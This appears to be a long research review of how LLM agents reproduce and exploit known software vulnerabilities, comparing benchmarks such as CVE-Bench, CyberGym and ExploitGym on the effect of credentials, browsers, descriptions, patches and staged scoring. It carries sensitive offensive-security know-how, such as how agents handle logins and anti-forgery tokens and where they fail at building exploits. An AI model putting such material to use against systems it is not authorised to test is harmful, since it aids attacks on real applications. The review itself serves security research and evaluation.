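The full benchmark gives a rough check on the token's effect. Its SQL injection group also appears to contain 12 CVEs, so it is probably the same set. When asked to write PoCs, OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 had a running copy of each application and the exact file and line of each flaw, but no listed credentials. It triggered none of the 12 flaws, while the same framework and model triggered eight with a token.

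The condition without login information produced one success, which fits the near-zero result expected if it simply repeated the ordinary PoC task. Since repeating the task without the token added almost nothing, the token is the most likely reason for the rise to eight successes.

The token may not be the only difference between the full benchmark and the credential experiment. On the full benchmark, only 3 of the 12 PoCs ran without an error. With a token, at least 8 must have run, because a PoC can't trigger a flaw without running. A PoC without a login often runs anyway and receives the login page instead of the data it requested. The token might still explain the increase, since a script that expects a list of books can crash when it tries to read the list from a login page. But the agents in the credential experiment may also have had a better-prepared target or clearer instructions.

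Liu and colleagues don't state what else these agents received, but some of it can be inferred. A login token exists only after someone has logged in to a running server, and OpenHands had set up only one of the 12 applications by itself. The researchers therefore almost certainly supplied running copies of the applications. They probably also supplied the location of each flaw, because when OpenHands had to find the flaws from their descriptions, it did not name the right file for any of them. It remains unknown which role each token had and whether the databases contained any data.

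SQL injection was also the only type of flaw on which this combination had no end-to-end success. A token may matter less for other types, particularly flaws in libraries that a PoC can call directly.

### Why logging in is hard from a command line

When a librarian logs in to Bookrail, the invented library application, they type a name and password and click a button, and the browser sends the login request and handles the response. An agent on a command line has to send the request and handle the response itself.

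To log in, the agent first has to download the login page and read the form. Besides the visible username and password fields, the form often has a hidden field with an anti-forgery token, a random value that the server checks to stop other websites from submitting the form as the user. The token usually works only with the session cookie that came with the same page, so the agent must keep the cookie and send both with the username and password. The server may then redirect the agent to another page and replace the cookie with a new one. Other forms on the site may have their own anti-forgery tokens.

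Some login pages contain no form when the agent downloads them, because a script builds the form in the browser. The agent then has to read the program's code to find where the browser would send the password. Other applications return a token that the agent must send in a request header instead of a cookie.

Login problems can be hard for an agent to detect. A server can return a success code even when it rejects a login, and an agent that checks only the code will continue without a session. A login with the wrong role, such as a reader account in Bookrail, also appears to work until the agent requests a restricted page. A session can expire between the agent's own test and the final check, so a reliable PoC has to log in each time it runs.

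He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All*, attribute the general difficulty to state, meaning the facts about a running application that affect whether the trigger works. For a web flaw, these include accounts and their privileges, sessions, tokens and records from earlier steps. They argue that an agent which builds this state while it attacks has conflicting aims, because building the state changes the application and the attack needs the application to stay the same.

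A logged-in agent can also lock itself out by submitting a form that changes its own password. *SpiderSapien* (2026) describes a web crawler and security scanner that uses a language model to fill in the forms it finds. Before the scanner submits a form, a model also checks whether the form could change the current user name or password.

An agent without administrator credentials might trigger a vulnerability but be unable to prove it, even when the attack itself requires no login. He et al. describe a flaw in Ghost, a publishing system, that lets anyone who knows a member's identifier cancel that member's newsletter subscriptions without logging in. The server's response looks the same whether or not anything has changed, so their system proved the effect by reading the member's record through the administrator's interface before and after the request.

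### The ban on browsers and the limits on time and money

Liu and colleagues barred all agents from using a browser to keep the comparison between frameworks fair, since OpenHands normally includes web browsing. The rule probably affected the three conditions differently. An agent with a token can send its requests directly, so it has little need for a browser. An agent that must log in has to do all the work described above, much of which a browser would handle. Part of the 22-point loss is therefore likely due to the rule rather than a limit of the agents. A browser might also have helped in the third condition, because a login screen would immediately show an agent what it lacks.

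The researchers blame part of the failure on the missing browser, since their agents could not log in as people do. But the 30 successes with self-login also came without a browser, so agents can evidently log in from a command line some of the time. A few of these flaws may need no login, which would explain the successes in the third condition, but those successes amount to at most one flaw in each combination.

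Any run that exceeded 60 minutes counted as a failure, and the budget was $2 for a single stage or $5 for a complete reproduction. If the agents in the credential experiment only had to write the PoC, their budget was presumably $2.

These limits probably mattered less than the ban on browsers. On the full benchmark, OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 took an average of 11.5 minutes and $0.79 to produce a successful PoC, and the other two frameworks took less time and money. A run could have cost twice as much and still stayed within the limits. However, these averages exclude failed runs, and an agent that tries one login after another might use up its budget.

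The researchers describe giving agents control of a real browser as a breakthrough for reproduction, but they did not test it. Other evidence on browsers is mixed. *HackWorld* (2025) tested computer-use agents, which operate a graphical screen much as a person does, on 36 vulnerable web applications. The agents often failed to plan multi-step attacks and used security tools badly. Lin et al. (2026), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, also found that agents struggle with tasks that require a graphical interface, even though their best agent produced work comparable to that of the strongest human participants. Neither finding is specifically about logging in. A login form is one of the simpler things to operate in a browser, so browser control could still help agents log in without making the rest of the attack any easier.

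### Preparing the login before the attack

The closest later evidence comes from He and colleagues' system, TAILOR, which handles login as a separate task before the attack. Its agents run mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and install the vulnerable application themselves, so they can usually create whatever accounts they need.

To reproduce a web flaw, TAILOR first uses a language model to work out the minimum state needed to trigger it, including the user's role. One agent then creates the accounts, sessions and tokens in the running application. If the flaw involves several users, another agent plans what each user owns and who should be refused access. TAILOR then chooses whether to use plain web requests, a browser or both. The attacking agent starts only after these steps, with the session ready. TAILOR reproduced 93 of 157 web CVEs (59.2%), with up to three attempts at each and a limit of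 $10 per CVE.

To measure what the preparation contributed, He and colleagues reran ten state-dependent web CVEs that TAILOR had already reproduced, this time without the prepared accounts and sessions, the role plan, the choice of channel and the related checks. The agents reported six successes, but the verifier confirmed only five. It rejected a CSRF case because the agent had sent the request directly, without the logged-in browser that such an attack exploits. The agents also made more tool calls, averaging 83.6 per case, up from 70.5.

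The drop from ten successes to five probably overstates the value of the preparation. The full system had already succeeded on all ten cases, so its score is ten by definition, but agents often fail when they repeat a task they once completed. A fair comparison would rerun the full system on the same cases. One of the five failures also happened while the agents were still building the environment, before they could have used a login.

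The experiment also removed much more than logins. One of the lost cases, in the log management program Graylog, depends on how the program processes messages. The agents still succeeded on flaws in Gradio and OliveTin that depend on sessions, even though nobody prepared the session for them. Unlike the agents without login information in the earlier experiment, these agents always had the means to get in. They had to do a step that had been prepared for them before, so their situation is closer to the condition in which the agent logs in.

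He and colleagues also report results by channel, for the 112 web CVEs with surviving records of the attack.

| How the agent triggered the flaw | Reproduced | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | 29 of 30 | 96.7% |
| Browser session combined with plain requests (hybrid) | 23 of 30 | 76.7% |
| Plain web requests | 26 of 34 | 76.5% |
| Browser and plain requests | 13 of 18 | 72.2% |

This is weaker support for browsers than it first appears, because the 112 cases include 91 of the system's 93 successes but only 21 of its 64 failures. The system also chose the channel to suit the flaw. It usually used a browser for cross-site scripting, a type on which TAILOR did well in general. For SQL injection, it uses plain requests by default, which fits the idea that the agents in the credential experiment needed a browser mainly to log in, if they needed one at all.

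### Agents with accounts from the start

Several 2026 projects avoid the problem by giving the agent an account. *VAST* (2026), which builds artificial vulnerable services for testing attack agents, includes in its prompt the address of the login endpoint and the user name and password of a low-privilege account. The agent can send web requests but has no browser. The prompt also instructs the agent to read the error message if the service rejects a request for lacking a token or role, and then to supply what is missing.

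Logging in with plain requests is much easier under those conditions because the service describes its requirements. Real applications often reveal less, partly for security reasons, and many login errors are deliberately vague.

*ATOBench* (2026), a test of how agents verify flaws when the target returns misleading evidence, also gives its agent identities, the target and the focus of the test at the start. The agent works with a command line and file tools. Supplying identities is sensible when the experiment is about verification, since a failed login would hide what the researchers want to measure. But the scores then don't reflect any difficulty the agent would have logging in.

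Scanners based on language models can handle a login page, at least in principle. *WebMaze* (2026), a study of defences against such scanners, gives the example of a scanner that finds a login form, submits valid credentials and then explores the pages behind it. In that example, the scanner only has to use credentials that already work.

Other designs separate the login from the rest of the work. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes AWE, a web testing system whose specialised agents share a persistent memory and a browser for checking results. This memory could help agents keep track of a session, although the survey does not report that benefit. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), a study of the security of multi-agent web systems, includes a prompt for an agent that only enters stored credentials. The agent must not pass them to other agents or invent any, and if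 none exist, it must report that and stop.

An agent that lacks login credentials should stop when it is doing an everyday web task. But when it is reproducing a vulnerability in an application it installed itself, it should create the account it needs and continue.

### No repeat with newer models

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the three-condition experiment with newer models. *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by members of the same research group, presents a system that separates mistakes in the attack plan from mistakes in the code. Of the 617 flaws in its tests, 387 are in JavaScript packages that a PoC calls directly, so there is usually no login to withhold. The paper cites the credential experiment as a reason for its design but does not repeat the experiment's conditions.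 *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on web flaws. The missing facts it supplied to the agents were the identity of the vulnerability and example PoCs, not credentials.

Newer models might well do better at logging in, but the rise in published CVE-Bench results is weak evidence about missing logins. The results that Fan and colleagues list start at 8% in March 2025, for one attempt in the zero-day setting, and reach 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Versions and tasks differ between these results. In addition, Zhu and colleagues supply an ordinary account, and their severity threshold favours flaws that need no login.

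## Experiments that vary the vulnerability information

Researchers have varied the information about the flaw much more often than the login. In a well-known early study, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), a GPT-4 agent exploited 13 of 15 known flaws (87%) when it had the CVE description and one (7%) when it didn't. Exploiting a flaw means using it to do some harm, such as reading secret data, so it usually takes more work than triggering the flaw. Several of the experiments below also measure exploitation.

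### With and without the CVE description

Members of the same group then tested whether a better-organised agent could succeed without the description. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent explores the website and makes a plan, a second assigns the work, and six specialists carry out the attacks. They tested it on 14 web flaws published between February and May 2024, after the training data for their version of GPT-4 ended, so the model is unlikely to have memorised them.

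Without the description, the team succeeded in 18% of single attempts and exploited 42% of the flaws (6 of 14) within five attempts. Zhu and colleagues give most of the comparison figures as ratios, which imply that a single agent exploited about 3 flaws without the description and about 11 with it. The team therefore exploited about 3 of the 8 flaws that the single agent could exploit only with the description.

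The two setups differed in more than the description, however. The single agent with the description also received the vulnerable endpoints, the addresses at which the flawed features accept requests, so it knew where to attack. The researchers also adjusted the team's prompts for each flaw to supply necessities such as a user account, and they gave each specialist five or six documents chosen from the web. Without the documents, the team's success rate for single attempts fell by more than half.

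CVE-Bench also tests agents without a description of the vulnerability (the zero-day setting) and with one (the one-day setting). Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-4o in three frameworks in both settings. In their results section, the best success rates are 13% without the description and 25% with it. But the introduction gives 13% as the agent team's best rate with the description, and according to the results section, AutoGPT had the highest rate and did better without the description. These statements can't all be true, so the paper doesn't reliably show the size of the gap.

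AutoGPT's odd result arose because, without a description, it sometimes found and exploited an easier flaw than the one in the CVE. A description can therefore direct an agent towards a harder target and lower its score on a benchmark that accepts any successful attack. AutoGPT also spent an average of about an hour on each task without the description and less than five minutes with it, so it may have given up too soon when it had the description.

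Fan and colleagues provide clearer figures for version 2.1 of the benchmark, from tests of four newer models: DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.5, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-235B. The table shows averages across the four models, calculated from the published results. The basic agent stays the same in every attempt, while CyberEvolver, the researchers' own system, revises its prompts and notes after each failure. The agent team uses the design from the 14-flaw study.

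| Agent | Attempts per task | Without description | With description | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 1 | 15% | 19% | 4 |
| Basic agent | 4 | 17% | 27% | 10 |
| Agent team | 4 | 24% | 28% | 4 |
| Basic agent | 16 | 17% | 31% | 14 |
| CyberEvolver | Up to 16 | 31% | 38% | 7 |

The description made little difference when the basic agent had a single attempt, but a large difference over 16 attempts. The extra attempts added about 12 points with the description and only 2 without it. The agent probably kept finding the same few easy flaws when it had no description, whereas a description let it keep working on the right flaw and sometimes succeed. A test that allows only one attempt could make the description look nearly useless.

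The more elaborate agents narrowed the gap between working with and without the description. With four attempts, the team beat the basic agent by 7 points without the description but by only 1 point with it. CyberEvolver did as well without the description as the basic agent did with it in 16 attempts. Exploring more widely and learning from failures can apparently make up for some missing information. However, some of these successes may have involved easier flaws, as AutoGPT's did.

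### Adding the crash location and the patch

Experimenters can withhold more than a description. In *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) defined four levels of information for 1,507 memory errors in 188 projects, mostly written in C and C++. They built the programs with sanitizers, checks that stop a program and report the error when it misuses memory. A PoC succeeds if it triggers a sanitizer in the vulnerable version but not in the patched one.

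Each level includes everything from the levels before it. The success rates are for OpenHands with GPT-4.1.

| Level | What the agent receives | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Source code of the vulnerable version | 3.5% |
| 1 | Also a description of the flaw | 9.4% |
| 2 | Also the stack trace from a known PoC, a list of the functions that were running at the crash, with files and line numbers | 13.1% |
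| 3 | Also the patch and the source code of the patched version | 17.1% |

Success rose at every level, and the description added the most, at about six points. It is fuller than many CVE entries. Wang and colleagues had a language model rewrite the developers' notes on each patch, and they excluded flaws whose notes lacked enough detail, such as the approximate location and cause. One description names the vulnerable function and the length check it lacks, while Bookrail's one-sentence entry names a feature but no function. An agent given an entry like Bookrail's would probably do worse than agents did at level 1 and gain more from the stack trace.

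At level 0, the agent may look for any flaw in the code, but only the one that the patch fixes counts. This makes the task harder, because an agent that finds a different real flaw fails. A low score doesn't mean that an agent can't find flaws. In a separate search of 431 projects with no description, GPT-4.1 found 7 previously unknown flaws and GPT-5 found 22.

Even at level 3, the agent failed on more than four out of five flaws. Much of the remaining difficulty seems to come from building the input. At level 1, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 43.5% of flaws whose known PoC is shorter than 10 bytes, but on fewer than 7% of those whose PoC is 100 bytes or longer. About two thirds of the PoCs in the benchmark are that long. A patch can show which check was missing, but the agent still has to construct, for example, a video file valid enough for the program to reach the flawed code.

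Extra attempts can help as much as extra information here too. At level 1, four frameworks with GPT-4.1 together reproduced 18.4% of the flaws, slightly more than OpenHands reproduced alone when it was given the patch.

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 flaws from bug bounty programmes, which pay people who report vulnerabilities. It gives the agent one of four levels of information about a flaw: none, its general class, the class and the title of the report, or the full report. Comparing results across these levels could separate the value of knowing the type of flaw from the value of knowing the details.

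A fixed sequence of levels has a drawback, because it can't show what a later item is worth without the earlier ones. CyberGym never supplies a patch without a description, for example. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, made the items independent. For each of 898 flaws in ordinary programs, Google's V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel, the experimenter can separately include or withhold:

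- a description of the flaw;
- an input that triggers it;
- the patch.

By default, the agent receives the description and the triggering input but not the patch. Varying these items could show what each contributes, but the paper reports no results for the different combinations. In its main results, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 tasks (17.5%) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13.4%), with a two-hour limit and standard defences switched off. Success required more than reproducing the flaw, which an agent can already do with the triggering input. The agent had to turn that input into an attack that runs unauthorised code.

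The results show that an agent with precise information about the intended flaw can still exploit a different one. GPT-5.5 ran unauthorised code in 210 tasks but used the intended flaw in only 120 of them. Claude Mythos Preview ran it in 226 and used the intended flaw in 157. When an agent used a different flaw, it had usually come across a more useful flaw nearby while studying the intended one. Less often, it had decided the intended flaw was unusable and looked for another. An oracle that checks only the final effect would count all of these cases as successes, and the problem is likely to be worse when the agent has no description.

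### From a description to the full code path

Zhao and colleagues added information in finer steps for 100 vulnerabilities in open-source PHP web applications. They prompted GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 directly to write PoCs, so neither model worked as an agent. In most of the experiments, the models had no tools and never saw what happened when a PoC ran. The results therefore show what a model can do with the text it receives. An agent given the same text might find more information itself.

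The flaws are 31 cases of cross-site scripting, 26 of SQL injection, 17 of CSRF, 14 of command injection and 12 of unrestricted file upload. In the first three conditions, each model wrote three PoCs for every flaw, and the researchers ran them by hand. A flaw counted as reproduced only if all three PoCs worked. This is much stricter than the rule in many agent studies, which count a flaw as reproduced if any of several attempts succeeds.

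| Information in the prompt | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 8% | 8% |
| Description and patch | 13% | 20% |
| Description, patch and the full text of the changed files | 21% | 34% |
| Description, patch and all relevant files | 25% to 29% | 41% to 45% |
| Description, patch and only the relevant functions | 38% | 54% |
| The same, with guided prompting and feedback | 68% | 72% |

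The ranges in the fourth row are inferred because Zhao and colleagues report that relevant functions gave 9 to 13 points more than relevant files, but don't state in the text which model had which gain. "Relevant" code includes the code that handles the attacker's input and the code that leads to it from a public page. The last three conditions also supply the address of that page.

A description alone was enough to reproduce eight flaws. Three of the descriptions explained how to exploit the flaw. The other five clearly identified the cause, such as the vulnerable component and parameter, and the code had no further protection to bypass. A description can therefore contain most of a PoC or almost none of it, so the average benefit of providing one depends on who wrote the entries.

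The fourth and fifth rows show that the amount of code also matters. Moving from the changed files to all the relevant files added 15 points across the two models combined. Cutting those files down to the relevant functions then added 22. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the surrounding code distracts the models. Some sets of files were also too long for the models to read, so the researchers had to shorten them.

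In the final condition, the prompt divided the work into nine steps for most types of flaw and included examples of the harder ones. The models also received two kinds of feedback. A second model built a small program that imitated the application's checks to show the first what happened to its input, and a debugger recorded how far the PoC got in the real application. Each kind of feedback allowed up to three rounds of corrections. People still had to run the PoCs and decide whether the attacks had worked.

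When given steps, examples and feedback from a running target, GPT-4o gained 30 points and DeepSeek-R1 gained 18, which nearly closed the gap between them. Because all three were added together, it's unclear how much each contributed. Zhao and colleagues describe the change as adaptive prompting, but the feedback also gave the models new information. This condition is closer to an agent with a human assistant than to the earlier prompts.

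### The route to the flawed code

Zhao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of context, and the models more often lacked navigation context, the route from a public page to the flawed code. In one example, the file that displays search results contains the flaw but refuses direct requests, so a visitor has to go through another page and choose the right mode. A model that sees only the flawed file could write a correct input but send it to an address that rejects it.

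The researchers examined the cases in which the models still failed with the description, patch and changed files.

| Model | Failures | Navigation context missing | Vulnerability context missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79 | 64 (81.0%) | 48 (60.8%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66 | 57 (86.4%) | 44 (66.7%) |

The counts are calculated from the published percentages. The two columns overlap because at least 33 of GPT-4o's failures and 35 of DeepSeek-R1's lacked both kinds of context. The paper's introduction says that 86.4% of failures "stem from" missing navigation context, which is too strong because the figure applies only to DeepSeek-R1 and many of those failures also lacked other context.

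Supplying the missing context is a better test of whether its absence caused the failures. The CSRF result is the most persuasive. Navigation context was missing in 13 of GPT-4o's 14 CSRF failures. When given the relevant functions, the model succeeded on 10 of the 17 flaws, up from 3. A CSRF attack consists mainly of a forged request, so the model mostly needs the correct address and parameters.

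For command injection, the same help raised GPT-4o's successes only from 3 to 4 of 14. The attacker's input often passes through several functions that change or filter it, and a model given all the code can still fail to work out what remains of the input. Even with guided prompting, both models reproduced only 8 of the 14.

The researchers extracted the routes by hand, so the experiment shows how a model performs when it is given the route. An agent with the repository and a running copy of the software could search for the route itself. Without navigation context, an agent may therefore need more time and attempts, while a model that can only answer a prompt has to guess.

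### A patch without a report

Zhao and colleagues and CyberGym both supply the description first and the patch later. In practice, the patch often comes first. *PoCEvolve* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 26,803 CVEs with a patch on GitHub and found that 97.1% of the patches appeared before the CVE entry. The median interval was 18 days and the mean was 147. These CVEs are only about 7% of the full catalogue, and all of them have a public patch, so the finding is little evidence about closed-source software. For open-source software, however, a patch without a report appears to be common.

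Tran and colleagues tested this on 190 flaws in JavaScript packages. They supplied the patch, the developer's message about it, and the package's code and documentation, but no vulnerability report. Even without a report, the developer's message can describe the flaw. One reads "(probably) fixed REDOS issues", which identifies the flaw as one that lets an attacker stall a program with text that is slow to match.

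The table compares four methods. PoCGen, an earlier system, combines a language model with program analysis. PoCEvolve analyzes failed attempts and rewrites the prompt.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 19.5% | 77.9% |
| Direct prompting with PoCEvolve | 28.4% | 85.3% |
| PoCGen | 48.4% | 64.2% |
| PoCGen with PoCEvolve | 58.4% | 79.5% |

With direct prompting, Qwen3.7-Plus succeeded on four times as many vulnerabilities as GPT-4o-mini when given the same information. Adding PoCGen's program analysis raised GPT-4o-mini's result by 29 points but lowered Qwen3.7-Plus's by 14, evidently because it made up for the weaker model's limitations but restricted the stronger model.

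PoCEvolve reached 71.7% in a second experiment that gave it full vulnerability reports, against 58.4% without them in the first. This 13-point difference is not a reliable measure of the value of a report, because some or all of it could come from the change of flaws. The second experiment used a larger set of 559 flaws, of which 30% were path traversal flaws, compared with only 5% in the first.

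The high scores may not apply to web applications either, because a PoC for a JavaScript package usually doesn't need a login or a route from a public page. Some of the flaws are also old. The one with the revealing message dates from 2018, so Qwen3.7-Plus may have seen its details during training.

### Do stronger models need less information?

A stronger model can reach a similar score with less information. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 scored 20% with the description and patch, almost the same as GPT-4o scored when it also had the changed files. With the changed files, DeepSeek-R1 scored 34%, close to the 38% that GPT-4o reached with every relevant function.

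But the stronger models in these experiments also gained more from additional information. The patch and changed files together raised DeepSeek-R1's score by 26 points and GPT-4o's by 13. On CVE-Bench, Kimi-K2.5 had the best results of Fan and colleagues' four models in both settings. Over 16 attempts, adding the description raised the basic agent's score by 17.5 points with Kimi-K2.5 and by 12.5 points with each of the other models. That difference is only two of the 40 tasks, so it is weaker evidence.

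When every model mostly fails without vulnerability information, it makes sense that stronger models benefit more from receiving it, because they can use it. A patch, for example, doesn't help a model that can't work out what input the old code would have accepted. The benefit should eventually fall as models learn to find the same facts themselves, but none of the paired experiments here tests a model near that point.

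More reasoning can raise success rates as much as more information does. On a random sample of 300 CyberGym tasks, GPT-5 succeeded on 7.7% with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with extensive reasoning, given the same descriptions and source code. That gain is larger than GPT-4.1's gain on the full benchmark from receiving both the stack trace and the patch, though the comparison is only approximate because the models differ.

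Better reasoning doesn't always help, however. In the study of 14 web flaws, Zhu and colleagues tried o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, in their agent team, and it did no better than the other models. They had designed the team around GPT-4, and an agent's design can limit a stronger model, as PoCGen's did with Qwen3.7-Plus.

### Why a gap can shrink

Suppose an older agent solves 10 of 40 tasks without the description and 25 with it, while a newer one solves 33 and 36. The gap has fallen from 15 tasks to 3. This drop has at least three possible explanations, which lead to different predictions about a newly discovered flaw.

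The newer agent may have become better at exploring programs and recognising mistakes. If so, it should also be able to reproduce new flaws without a description. Or it may have memorised the 40 flaws, in which case it would do much worse on new ones.

Third, the test may have become too easy. An agent that already solves 33 tasks without the description can gain at most 7 from it, or fewer if some of the tasks are faulty. On harder flaws, the description might matter as much as before. More than one explanation can apply, since a capable agent may remember some flaws and find others.

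CyberGym offers some evidence on memorisation. It compared four models' success rates on flaws disclosed before and after their training cutoffs, with the description supplied, and found no statistically significant difference for any model. The rates were nearly identical for three of the models, but GPT-4.1 succeeded on 9.7% of the earlier flaws and 5.6% of the later ones. With only 142 later flaws, a real drop of that size could easily fail to reach significance.

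GPT-4.1 succeeded on 5 of the 142 later flaws without the description and 8 with it. On the full benchmark, the description raised its success rate from 3.5% to 9.4%, a much larger proportional gain. The numbers for later flaws are small enough that chance could explain the difference between the two gains, but a description may also help a model recall a flaw it has already read about. If so, memorisation could widen the gap between results with and without a description as well as narrow it.

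The third explanation matters most for the high scores that developers now report. CVE-Bench supplies no source code, so OpenAI's 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex on version 1.0 appears to have been achieved without source code. If OpenAI also withheld the vulnerability description, adding it could raise the score by at most 10 points, no matter how much descriptions help on harder flaws. If OpenAI supplied the description, the score doesn't measure how the model performs without one.

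A score achieved without source code doesn't show that the code is unnecessary, because the model may have memorized parts of these open-source applications. Measuring how much the code helps would require a matching run with the code supplied, preferably on vulnerabilities newer than the model and in software that appears little in its training data.

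## Tests that score each stage separately

Before an agent can use a description, a patch or a password, it usually has to get the vulnerable program running. If it fails, the run scores zero, just like a run in which the agent installed everything correctly but wrote a PoC that doesn't work. A single end-to-end score therefore doesn't show what the agent lacked, so some researchers score each stage separately.

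### How an early failure hides later skill

Suppose that two agents each make many attempts at the Bookrail flaw, with these chances of success at each stage:

| Stage | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Install Bookrail | 30% | 90% |
| Find the flawed code | 80% | 80% |
| Write a PoC that triggers the flaw | 75% | 25% |
| All three | 18% | 18% |

The agents have the same overall score but need different help. Agent A is good at writing PoCs, but in 70 of every 100 runs it never has a working copy of Bookrail to attack.

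Ground-truth injection reveals the difference. If the researchers give both agents a working copy, agent A's success rate rises to 60% and agent B's to 20%. If they also reveal the location of the flawed code, the rates rise to 75% and 25%, which are the agents' true PoC-writing rates.

Early failures hide more about how an agent would do on later steps when tasks are longer, because small error rates compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps in a row. At 99.5%, that rises to about 138 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this kind of reasoning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that a small gain in accuracy on single steps can greatly increase the length of task a model can finish. The calculation assumes that any error ends the task, but an agent that notices a failed step can often repeat it.

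### Stage scores on 80 web vulnerabilities

Liu and colleagues scored agents separately on three single-stage tasks and on the end-to-end task. They chose OpenHands, SWE-agent and CAI from 20 agents after a trial on three CVEs, so these were strong agents for mid-2025.

The table shows how many of the 80 flaws each combination succeeded on, calculated from the published percentages. An agent counts as finding the right file or line if it was among the agent's first three guesses.

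| Framework and model | Environment works | Right file | Right line | PoC runs | PoC triggers flaw | End to end, one try | End to end, three tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4 | 23 | 37 | 19 | 56 | 17 | 8 | 18 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 32 | 14 | 42 | 8 | 5 | 11 |
| OpenHands, GPT-4.1 | 26 | 43 | 25 | 45 | 13 | 11 | 16 |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 | 40 | 22 | 47 | 9 | 7 | 12 |
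| SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 30 | 17 | 45 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| SWE-agent, GPT-4.1 | 20 | 37 | 20 | 53 | 11 | 9 | 15 |
| CAI, Claude Sonnet 4 | 28 | 45 | 26 | 45 | 12 | 6 | 10 |
| CAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 | 40 | 21 | 27 | 14 | 3 | 8 |
| CAI, GPT-4.1 | 29 | 47 | 28 | 20 | 16 | 8 | 13 |

Environment setup succeeded for only 20% to 39% of the flaws. It was also the most expensive stage. With OpenHands and Claude Sonnet 4, a successful setup took an average of 18 minutes and cost an average of $1.17, compared with 4 minutes and $0.23 for finding a flaw. The best end-to-end result was 18 flaws (22.5%) within three tries.

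With every model, CAI set up the most environments and found the right file most often, but had the lowest end-to-end success rate within three tries. Liu and colleagues attribute OpenHands' better end-to-end results partly to its tools for reasoning and for finishing a task. They also note that CAI often failed to produce files in the required form, or at all. Some end-to-end failures may therefore come from trouble connecting the stages and delivering the result, which single-stage tests measure poorly.

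Multiplying the stage scores doesn't predict the end-to-end score either, since the product was too low for eight of the nine combinations. For OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4, the setup rate times the trigger rate is 6%, but the agent succeeded end to end in 10% of single tries. The product is probably too low because the same flaws are easy at every stage. A small library that installs with one command also tends to be easy to attack, because the PoC can call it directly.

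Separate scores can also show which stage benefits from a change to the agent. Liu and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning on ten of the flaws. With extended reasoning, OpenHands set up 7 environments instead of 6 and found the right file for 7 flaws instead of 4, but no framework triggered more flaws. Ten flaws are too few to rule out a benefit to triggering, and extra reasoning helped GPT-5 a great deal on CyberGym's memory errors.

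### When a PoC runs but doesn't work

The execution rate, which is how often a PoC runs without an error, was far above the trigger rate for most combinations. OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 56 PoCs that ran, but only 17 of them triggered the flaw. Over all nine combinations, 380 PoCs ran and 107 of those (28%) triggered the flaw.

These counts treat both rates as shares of all 80 flaws. Liu and colleagues define the trigger rate as a share of the PoCs that ran, but under that definition some of the published percentages would require a fractional number of PoCs. All of the percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 80.

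As in the Bookrail case, a PoC can run to the end and receive only an error page or a login form. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to missing logins and to the exact conditions and request sequence needed to trigger a flaw.

The size of the gap varied widely, though. SWE-agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 45 PoCs that ran, of which 7 worked, whereas CAI with GPT-4.1 wrote 20 that ran, of which 16 worked. A high execution rate is therefore weak evidence that an agent is good. A script that checks the server's response may stop with an error when it gets the wrong page, while one without that check will continue.

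Models can also fail to write working attacks even when they have the details of the weakness. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gave nine models explicit information about a weakness and asked for an attack. On average, 69% of the attacks ran without syntax errors and 26% had the intended effect. Nearly half of the failed attacks lacked required parameters; one attack needed twelve, and GPT-4o supplied four. In about a third of the failed attacks, the model had changed or removed unusual characters that the attack needed, apparently mistaking them for errors.

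The 26% may be too high. The published formulas define the rates for running and working as shares of all attempts. An attack must run to work, so the working rate should not exceed the running rate. Yet for command-line attacks, Qwen-Plus scores 61% for running and 80% for working. If the working rate is really a share of the attacks that ran, fewer than 26% of all attempts produced a working attack.

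### Results by type of flaw

Liu and colleagues broke down the results of OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 by type of flaw. The counts below are inferred from the published percentages.

| Type of flaw | Flaws | Environment works | PoC runs | PoC triggers flaw | End to end, three tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype pollution | 8 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5 (63%) |
| CSRF | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 (60%) |
| Path traversal | 11 | 5 | 9 | 3 | 4 (36%) |
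| Cross-site scripting | 19 | 4 | 15 | 2 | 3 (16%) |
| SSRF | 13 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 2 (15%) |
| Remote code execution | 12 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 (8%) |
| SQL injection | 12 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 (0%) |
| All | 80 | 23 | 56 | 14 | 18 (23%) |

The difference between prototype pollution and remote code execution is probably too large to be due to chance alone, even with groups this small. The order in the middle of the table is much less meaningful, since one more success would have moved remote code execution from 8% to 17%, ahead of both SSRF and cross-site scripting.

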